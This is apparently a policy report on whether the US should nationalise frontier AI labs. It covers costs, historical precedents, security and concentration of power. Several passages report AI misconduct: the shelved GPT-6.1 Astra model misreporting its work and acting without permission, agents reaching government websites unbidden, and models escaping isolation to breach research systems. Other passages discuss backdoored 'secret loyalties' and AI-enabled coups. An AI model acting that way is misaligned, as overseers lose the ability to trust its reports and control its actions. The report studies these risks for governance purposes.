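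A state project could also free chips for research by serving fewer customers, but the Treasury would have to replace any lost revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Rival AI labs hide their training techniques from one another, so each spends money on experiments that have already failed at another lab. If the state merged the labs, their researchers could start sharing methods within weeks and at little cost, though most of the gain would come only once.

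Some supporters of pooling expect companies to run out of money. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argued that if costs kept rising, only the richest companies and states could afford frontier training, and proposed that the United States and its allies do the training in a joint public-private project. So far investors have covered the rising costs, with more than $250 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 alone.

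Extra money speeds research only if researchers know what to spend it on. Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that a crash programme works once scientists can split a problem into well-defined parts and work on them in parallel. Even if the American government had spent 40% of national income on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935. By 1942 physicists could list the remaining problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives. Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that AI had probably not reached that stage, partly because no lab had attracted even a few billion dollars a year. Labs now attract that much, which suggests that AI may have reached it, although heavy investment only proves that investors believe more money will speed progress.

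Private investors already fund AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. That project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4% of American national income at their peak, according to Levin and Maas, which would be roughly $125 billion a year today. OpenAI and Anthropic together cost about $150 billion a year to run, though a good part of that goes on serving customers. To multiply their effort by ten, the US government would have to spend about $1.5 trillion a year, more than a fifth of the federal budget.

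A government can help more with electricity and building permits. It can put data centres on federal land, shorten environmental reviews and give a project priority for scarce equipment such as transformers. Even with this help, it would take a year or more to get chips running, because the site still has to be built. These steps also don't require nationalisation. In 2025, for example, the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge, for private AI data centres.

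### The Genesis Mission

The federal government already pools AI resources in the Genesis Mission, a programme Trump launched on 24 November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project and puts the Department of Energy in charge. The department must build a platform that combines its supercomputers, cloud computing and federal scientific data with AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The programme aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

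Genesis is much milder than nationalisation. Companies join voluntarily, the US government gains no say over their frontier models, and the programme trains specialised models for science instead of racing to build AGI. It is still a useful test of whether the government can pool private and public resources quickly.

The order could not supply new money or legal powers (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025, *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*), so the programme depends on Congress and on what others contribute. Around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in compute, model access and other help (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis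 Mission*). Microsoft promised $60 million, which *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) calls a drop in the bucket. Together, the companies' contributions are worth about a quarter of what Anthropic alone spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

In July the department selected its first 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, although 157 companies take part, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department added six first-phase projects and 12 second-phase awards, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super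 Intelligence* (2026). The second-phase awards total $159 million and fund work such as simulating a fusion device and designing enzymes.

The main achievements of the first year are a platform, funded research teams and a consortium of about 70 organisations. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, said in October that the second-phase teams had "already demonstrated what is possible". But the department chose most of the teams only in July, so it is too early to tell whether they are making science more productive. The executive order requires a yearly report to the president on measurable advances, publications and prototypes. The first was due on 24 November, and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

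Money is the immediate problem. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work, Wilkinson reports, and Gil says funding limits the programme. According to Zhang, Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting money from other research to pay for it. If those reports are right, some of the pooling moves money from one kind of science to another.

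### What would slow it down

Nationalising AI development would disrupt research at first. Google merged its two AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released the first Gemini model that December, so a merger need not stop work for long. But those groups already had the same owner and used the same chips. Merging OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be harder, because they are separate companies that use different mixes of chips, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction.

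Researchers could also leave within weeks of an announcement. The government would have to pay employees for their shares, which would make many of them rich enough to quit, and it could no longer offer them shares that might rise in value. Congress dealt with part of this problem in 1946, when it exempted the Atomic Energy Commission's staff from civil-service rules so that the commission could hire scientists freely (Buck, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, 1983). A new AI project could have the same exemption. Departures would matter less if AI came to do most of the research, as Aschenbrenner expected, because the project would depend more on chips than on people.

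Federal buying rules would slow the project from its first large contract. They usually require open competition, and a losing bidder can file a protest that may hold up the work for about 100 days. When Congress misses its budget deadline, agencies run on temporary funding and generally cannot start new programmes. The Department of Energy is in that position now, with its spending held at 2026 levels until at least 11 December. Congress can write exceptions to these rules, but only if it foresees the need.

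The effects of losing competition would probably take years to show. A private lab that bets on a poor method loses customers to a rival with a better one, but the head of a single project could stay with a poor method for a long time because nobody would have a better model to prove the mistake. The nuclear programme guarded against this by paying for duplication. The Manhattan Project enriched uranium in several ways at once and built two bomb designs. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because critics thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. An AI project could also keep rival teams, but it would give up much of what it hoped to save by merging.

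### What patent secrecy did to invention

During the Second World War, the US government ordered about 11,200 inventions kept secret, then released most of them on a single day. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, by the economist Daniel Gross (2022), uses this episode to measure how secrecy affects later research.

A law of July 1940 let the Patent Office suspend a patent application and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. Patent examiners picked out applications related to defence and passed them to reviewers from four agencies, including the War Department. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift an order early. Inventors could not appeal, and those who broke an order risked up to two years in prison, though they could offer the invention to the government and seek payment later. The orders covered about one application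 in 25, but more than half of those in radar and cryptography at the peak. Nearly all the remaining orders ended on 30 November 1945.

Reviewers chose important inventions for secrecy, so secret patents later drew more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same kind and year. A simple comparison would therefore make secrecy appear to help research. Gross avoided this problem by using the fact that the secrecy orders ended together, which meant they delayed patents by about two and a half years for 1940 applications but hardly at all for 1945 ones. He compared secret patents with public ones from the same technical class and filing year, and checked whether the gap between them changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. As a further check, he used about 13,000 patents that reviewers had considered but left public. He excluded the Manhattan Project's patents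 because they stayed secret after the war.

Across all patents, the length of secrecy had no clear effect on whether later patents cited an invention. But longer secrecy made citation less likely for inventors without government research contracts, whose secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The difference appeared in patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work for a few years but not permanently. Gross found no detectable effect for government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

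Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Gross compared how firms' patenting changed after the war with the share of their wartime applications that had been made secret. A firm whose applications in a field had all been made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with almost no secret applications. For firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the gap was 67 points. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was again absent among contractors. Some of these firms may have kept inventing and stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks that less likely, because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones.

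The evidence on commercial use comes from one company, the chemical manufacturer Du Pont. Gross searched Du Pont's product catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. The secrecy orders did achieve their purpose, since the new terms from secret patents spread through books and other patents only after the secrecy ended.

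The result for contractors probably carries over best to AI. Researchers inside a national project would have a government customer and some permission to share, like the wartime contractors, while start-ups and universities would resemble the small firms. The size of the effect carries over much less well. Inventors apply for patents expecting to publish, whereas frontier labs already keep most of their training methods secret, so state secrecy would remove less from public view. Outsiders could still lose access to the models, the papers that labs do publish, and the ideas that researchers bring when they change jobs. AI also moves much faster than wartime chemistry, so a delay of two and a half years would cover several generations of models. However, outsiders might rediscover a method long before the secrecy ended.

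Gross could not establish whether secrecy reduced American invention overall, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before and after the war.

### The civilian reactor monopoly, 1946 to 1954

Nuclear power is an example of state control over a whole technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all reactors and their fuel. It also gave the Atomic Energy Commission control of technical information and banned private commercial use. The commission was supposed to develop peaceful uses as well as weapons, but the Cold War soon made weapons the priority. By 1953 its factories worked almost entirely for the military, according to Buck.

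Civilian nuclear work continued on a small scale. In December 1951, engineers at the US Atomic Energy Commission's test station in Idaho produced a token amount of electricity from an experimental reactor. The commission gave a few industry committees access to restricted information, but power companies that wanted to build reactors could not get the data they needed. At congressional hearings in 1953, the companies' representatives said that progress depended on easing these restrictions (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*).

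Congress ended the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954 mainly because officials feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. The United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and thought that countries short of energy would move closer to Moscow if the Soviets won it. President Dwight Eisenhower also wanted to show that atomic energy had uses besides bombs, and by then the armed forces had enough uranium. The new act let companies own reactors under licence and see much more of the technical data. The government continued to own the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964.

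By August 1955 five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, which pleased the commission but disappointed its overseers in Congress. Most utilities hesitated because nuclear plants would cost more than coal plants and might have accidents. The monopoly had held back civilian reactors, but it was not the only obstacle. Walker and Wellock describe high costs as a major one.

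The American nuclear programme was slow to produce civilian power largely because it put the military first. State ownership alone does not explain the delay, since state projects in two other countries moved faster. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in June 1954, and Britain opened a much larger nuclear power station in 1956, more than a year before the first full-scale American one. The American military work did later help industry, and many commercial plants used a type of reactor that the navy had developed for submarines. A national AI project that put defence first might likewise produce useful civilian technology, but years late. The delay would do more harm than it did in 1946, when there was no civilian nuclear industry to interrupt.

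### Foreign-born researchers and security clearances

A secret project needs staff with security clearances, and in the United States only citizens can normally hold one. A foreigner with rare skills can get limited access to some classified information, but not to Top Secret information. In 2025 a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, so even eligible researchers might spend much of the project's first year waiting unless officials granted them temporary access.

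Figures on the citizenship of frontier-lab staff are scarce, but the field as a whole depends heavily on immigrants. Of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. In June 2025 Meta named eleven recruits to its new superintelligence team in an internal memo. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China.

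These numbers overstate how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, because many immigrants have become citizens. In MacroPolo's count, 63% of the leading researchers earned their first degree abroad. If half of them were now citizens, the rule would still exclude nearly a third of the leading researchers. Those excluded could not quickly become citizens, since immigrants usually have to hold permanent residence for five years before applying, and Chinese and Indian applicants often wait years for permanent residence.

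The effect depends on how much of the work the government classifies. A rule that covered only military versions of a model would not affect most researchers, while one that covered the weights and training methods would affect nearly everyone who builds the model. Export controls can have a similar effect without requiring clearances. In June 2026, the cut-off kept Anthropic's own foreign employees from using two of its models. Genesis has so far been less restrictive, as its founding order demands strict vetting of users but does not require them to be citizens.

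The researchers a lab excluded might still stay in the country. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Many have reasons to stay, including families and well-paid jobs elsewhere in the industry. But those researchers were free to work on frontier AI, and they might choose differently if the government barred them from it.

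The Manhattan Project made exceptions for foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, a year after Italy and the United States had gone to war. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, including the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, who made important contributions to the bomb and passed its design to the Soviet Union.

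## Whether a state programme would be safer and harder to steal from

Moving AI into a state programme would not by itself keep spies out. Klaus Fuchs spied from inside the Manhattan Project, one of the most heavily guarded projects in American history. A single project would probably be harder for criminals and weaker states to steal from than today's labs are, but it might be no harder for China, which would have more reason to try. With no American rivals, the project could also delay a dangerous model more easily, unless the government believed it was losing a race with China. Congress could get much of the same security and ability to delay by imposing common rules on private labs.

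### Why one project could afford to wait

Suppose a lab finds that its new model deceives users. Fixing it would take three months, and a rival will release a comparable model in one. If the lab waits, it loses customers, and the public may be no safer because people will use the rival's model. If the leading American labs all belonged to one project, its director could spend three months fixing the model without losing customers to a domestic competitor.

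A state project could apply a single set of "pause thresholds", test results at which work must stop, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Private labs have published their own thresholds, but competition weakens them. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for instance, let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

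A merger might also lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more time for a pause, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note for the research organisation Forethought. Pooling chips would speed up development at first, which would let the project slow down later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when they think safety work matters most. A country could pause for six months and stay in front if it were eight months ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. The argument holds only if China does not speed up by as much in response.

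Ending the domestic race may help less than it first appears to. Teams inside one project can race each other, as Los Alamos and Livermore did. Hadshar and Davidson also think regulation could slow a race between private labs, so the fair comparison is between a single project and several well-regulated companies.

### Why it might not stop

If the US government created a single project, its motive would most likely be to beat China. Hadshar and Davidson think this would make a pause politically harder at the crucial moment, even if the American lead had grown. A director who asked for six months of safety work would be asking the president to risk the goal that justified the project.

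The Manhattan Project kept going after its original reason had disappeared. The United States built the bomb because it feared Germany would get one first. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were nowhere near a weapon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team, left Los Alamos soon afterwards, and he is the only scientist known to have quit for reasons of conscience. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several other scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. They had even accepted a very small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. The country was at war, though, and a peacetime project might be easier to stop.

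Governments sometimes stop dangerous programmes during a rivalry. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union, which secretly expanded its own. But Nixon's advisers thought these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. A president who expected superintelligence to decide the contest with China would find it much harder to stop an AI programme.

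Merging the labs would also remove the competitors who are best placed to find a lab's mistakes, since they have the skill to examine its models and a motive to publicise their faults. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. Hadshar and Davidson add that labs publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their competitors. A single project could set up an internal team of critics, but they would answer to the same leadership as the builders.

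Outside researchers cannot correct work they are not allowed to see. In March 1954, American weapons scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. They had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. The bomb yielded 15 megatons and spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody can know whether outside physicists would have caught the error, but because the work was secret, very few people had the chance.

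Private labs also keep many secrets, but their staff can resign and warn the public, whereas an employee of a classified project could go to prison for giving similar warnings. In September 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that this followed resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers, and disclosures that AI agents had worked together to break out of test environments.

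### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that because of safety concerns it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. People who favour nationalisation on safety grounds argue that competition discourages such decisions. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did worse than the previous version on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report. It was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, pressed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when that might be unsafe.

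OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said its latest model "didn't quite meet the bar", NPR reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission.

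So a company with strong competitors will sometimes hold back a more capable model, which is evidence against the view that only a state monopoly could do so. But OpenAI probably lost little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). According to Siddiqui, the company was also so short of computing capacity that it had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

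The model's faults also gave the lab a commercial reason to withhold it, since few companies want to pay for an assistant that falsely reports that it has done the work. That reason is weaker when a model serves customers well but endangers other people, for example by making biological weapons easier to build.

Political pressure makes OpenAI's motives harder to read, because a company might reasonably give up a month of sales to avoid stricter regulation. OpenAI announced the decision the day before the White House safety accord. In June the administration had asked it to stagger the release of another model, GPT-5.6, with customer-by-customer approval (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026). Altman said in September that focusing on safety would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam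 Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities. The company's leaders can reject that advice, though a board committee oversees them. Even an unreleased model can be dangerous, because someone could steal it and the developer could still use it for research.

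OpenAI does not think labs can rely on acting alone, because a lab that holds back can lose ground to competitors. In a post on 30 November, it said its own pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It proposed common capability thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, but left open where the first threshold should be and how a lab would pass it. In the same post, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI defended competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power. Shared thresholds could give private labs the main safety advantage of a single project, provided that someone could enforce them.

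### One large target or several smaller ones

A spy who wants to copy a frontier model can steal its weights or learn how to train one like it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls the training methods "algorithmic secrets" and considers protecting them even more urgent than protecting the weights. The methods are partly in code and partly in researchers' heads, so a lab can lose them through a hacked laptop or a bribed employee.

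A project's "attack surface" is all the places where an intruder could try to get in. If three labs merge, a spy has fewer security systems to probe and perhaps fewer models to copy. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that some of the attack surface grows with a project's total size, since every employee and building is another possible way in. A project much larger than the labs it replaced could have more weak points than all of them combined. Merging would also do little at first to reduce the number of buildings, because the project would inherit the labs' scattered data centres.

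Supporters of a merger reply that security depends less on total size than on the least secure lab. If several companies have models of similar ability, a thief needs to steal from only one of them, so strong security at the others doesn't help. More companies also mean more groups of people who could leak. This argument is weaker if the least secure lab is well behind the others, because its model is then less valuable.

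Suppose, for illustration, that each of three labs has a 20% chance of having its best model stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one model is stolen is then 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A single merged project with the same defences would face a 20% chance. Merging would make a theft more likely only if the more valuable target attracted attacks good enough to raise that chance above 49%. The three labs could reach the same 20% overall risk without merging if each cut its own risk to about 7%.

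A single project would be a more valuable target because a thief could get the country's best model and all of its pooled methods at once. Merging the labs would also show foreign intelligence services which target mattered most. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, before its defences were ready. They conclude that a merger would be more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to mount a serious attack and would have a stronger motive.

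State backing has not always protected secrets. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property for the F-35 fighter aircraft, yet China stole many of the designs and used them to build a similar aircraft, according to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The F-35 had well over a thousand suppliers, and a national AI project would also depend on suppliers, including chipmakers, cloud companies and builders. Even the NSA lost control of some of its hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in 2016, and North Korean hackers used one in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

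The research organisation RAND found that, without state help, labs may be unable to stop a determined government from stealing weights, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. RAND's highest security level is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The essay *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that companies are a long way from that sort of protection, and that introducing it would considerably slow their research, including safety research.

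Labs avoid the security measures that might work because those measures would slow them down relative to rivals, according to Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. A single national project would not face that pressure from domestic rivals. The government could also remove the pressure by requiring the same protection from every leading lab, since none would then fall behind the others by complying. Officials would have to inspect the labs regularly, because a company could save time and money by cheating. OpenAI already supports legal security requirements in principle. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to make developers secure the systems they control.

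The intruder may also be the AI itself. The same OpenAI document describes a test in which the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. The models also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. A state project could make a similar mistake. Keeping training computers physically disconnected from the internet, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, would help against both foreign hackers and escaping models. A private lab could do the same, though neither a lab nor a state project could use disconnected computers to serve the public online.

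### Which safeguards need a takeover

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development, but proposes seven safety features in case it does. Congress could require private labs to adopt five of them, and the government could carry out the other two without owning a lab.

| Safety feature | What it involves | How it could work without nationalisation |
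|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Regular tests, urgent warnings and protection for staff who object | A legal duty on every lab |
| Pauses | Staff can halt training, and work resumes only after a safety review | A legal duty, with the same thresholds for all |
| Oversight board | Independent experts approve large training runs and internal uses | A federal licensing commission |
| Audit | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the risk | Inspectors with access to each lab |
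| Geopolitical planning | An office tracks rival countries and prepares for crises | A government office |
| Verification | Researchers develop ways to check compliance with AI treaties | A national laboratory |
| Automated research | Limits on how far AI may speed up AI research | A licence condition, though hard to police |

The reporting rules would require tests at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed danger. Staff could object anonymously, through a representative, to a panel outside their chain of command. The panel would have to settle the dispute as well as record it. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

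The pause rules resemble Toyota's practice of letting any worker on the production line stop it by pulling a cord. A junior researcher who saw an imminent danger could halt a training run through a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt.

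The technical team would have to present a safety case before each major stage, from the start of training to giving a model new permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Work could continue only if two-thirds of the board, or some other supermajority, agreed.

Private labs already do some of this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight among the features of labs' policies. California and the European Union legally require some safety practices, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets their requirements. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It calls for requiring structured safety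 documentation before a lab continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. It treats full safety cases as a later goal.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on how much AI can speed up research, because if AI made research thirty times faster, people might need to spend thirty times as many hours reviewing it. The limit would be difficult to enforce in either a state programme or private labs. Inspectors could count chips and read records, but they would struggle to measure how much of a lab's progress came from its own models. A single state project would have fewer places to inspect, but its leaders would have a strong reason to raise the limit if they thought China had none.

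Safety cases create a similar problem. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks scientists may be unable to write convincing ones for very advanced models with current methods, so a project that followed the rules would have to accept delays. A board could enforce those delays only if its decisions were binding. Its membership could follow that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five experts confirmed by the Senate, no more than three of them from one party. But the Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, so a closer model for the new board's powers is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for power plants it does not own.

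Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a separate regulator. The government's weapons plants mostly stayed outside the new commission's licensing system. By the late 1980s, their pollution and safety failures were so serious that Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee them. In 1989 the FBI raided one of the plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over suspected environmental crimes. The weapons plants were older and did dirtier work than the power stations, so their record does not prove that state ownership made them less safe. But it is a good reason to give any state AI project a regulator outside the department that runs it.

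## How state control shifts political power at home

A president who wants to abuse power needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, civil servants, analysts and the companies that supply the government's technology. If frontier AI were nationalised, the president would no longer need the companies, and capable AI could reduce the number of other people needed. But voters did not choose the people who run the labs today, and public ownership would bring constitutional limits and audits that private companies can mostly avoid. The risk of abuse is greatest if one project is the country's only source of frontier models and the president controls it.

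### Why AI loosens the checks on a government

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. One commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators out. The Assembly voted to lift martial law within hours, and when the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited the soldiers' reluctance for that quick vote. AI-controlled drones would have followed such orders without delay unless their builders had trained them to refuse.

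Surveillance also takes a lot of people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million citizens, or roughly one for every 180. The United States would need nearly 1.9 million staff to match that ratio. American agencies can already collect or buy far more data, including phone locations from commercial brokers, than their analysts could read. AI can read that data, so the number of analysts no longer limits how many people a government can watch.

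A government that controlled the best models could also keep them from the people who are supposed to check it. Hadshar and Davidson argue in their note for Forethought that competing companies have a strong reason to sell their best models widely, but that a single project would not have one. Congressional staff examining a budget, or judges examining a surveillance programme, might then have much weaker tools than the officials responsible for it.

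Congress and the courts already depend on the executive for some of their AI. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, an executive agency, to supply a government version of its model Claude to all three branches, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Congress and the courts can buy other models themselves today, but they could not if the executive owned the only good one.

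### The routes to a seizure of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest account of how AI could help someone seize power. They focus on future systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

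One danger is a workforce of AI systems that obeys only the person at the top. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. If AI did their jobs, whoever decided which orders the AI obeyed would no longer have to persuade them. Nationalisation would transfer that decision from company executives, who might abuse it themselves, to the president's appointees.

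Someone involved in training a model could also give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but works for one person's benefit. If the model helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. A state project could probably protect itself against a rogue engineer better than a start-up could, by vetting staff and requiring two people to approve every change. But it would be less protected against its own leaders, because there would be fewer rival labs to expose them.

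Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Nationalisation makes this more likely, almost by definition, if it merges the labs, but not necessarily if the government buys one lab and leaves the others independent.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways plotters could use these advantages. Merging the labs under the state would affect each differently.

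| Route | With several private labs | With a single state project |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup: plotters take over the armed forces | Plotters need control of AI from several suppliers | Easier for whoever controls the project, harder for other officers |
| Self-built force: a private group builds its own AI-run army | A lab's leaders have the models but must hide the weapons from the state | Much harder, because the state holds the models |
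| Autocratisation: an elected leader dismantles the checks on office | The leader must persuade or coerce companies, often in public | Easier, because the leader can give orders directly |

Nationalisation reduces the risk that company executives will use AI to seize power, but increases the risk that a president will. History suggests the second risk is greater. Elected leaders have dismantled checks on their power many times, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela, while no company has overthrown a modern democracy by force. Advanced AI could make a private coup more feasible than ever, but a company would still have to build an army without the government noticing.

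Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, shared access to frontier systems, and buying AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. A single project could adopt all of these except the use of several suppliers. It could also let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But its leaders could later withdraw that access without losing customers to a rival, so Hadshar and Davidson consider such arrangements weaker than real competition.

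### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows what an American government can do when a private lab refuses a demand. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the military used the model or block a particular use.

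In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude's use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

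The American raid in Venezuela that captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January made the disagreement worse. News reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. Under Secretary Emil Michael later wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

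On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from federal agencies and their contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

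Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. He made the formal designation on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Meanwhile, the department kept negotiating with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here".

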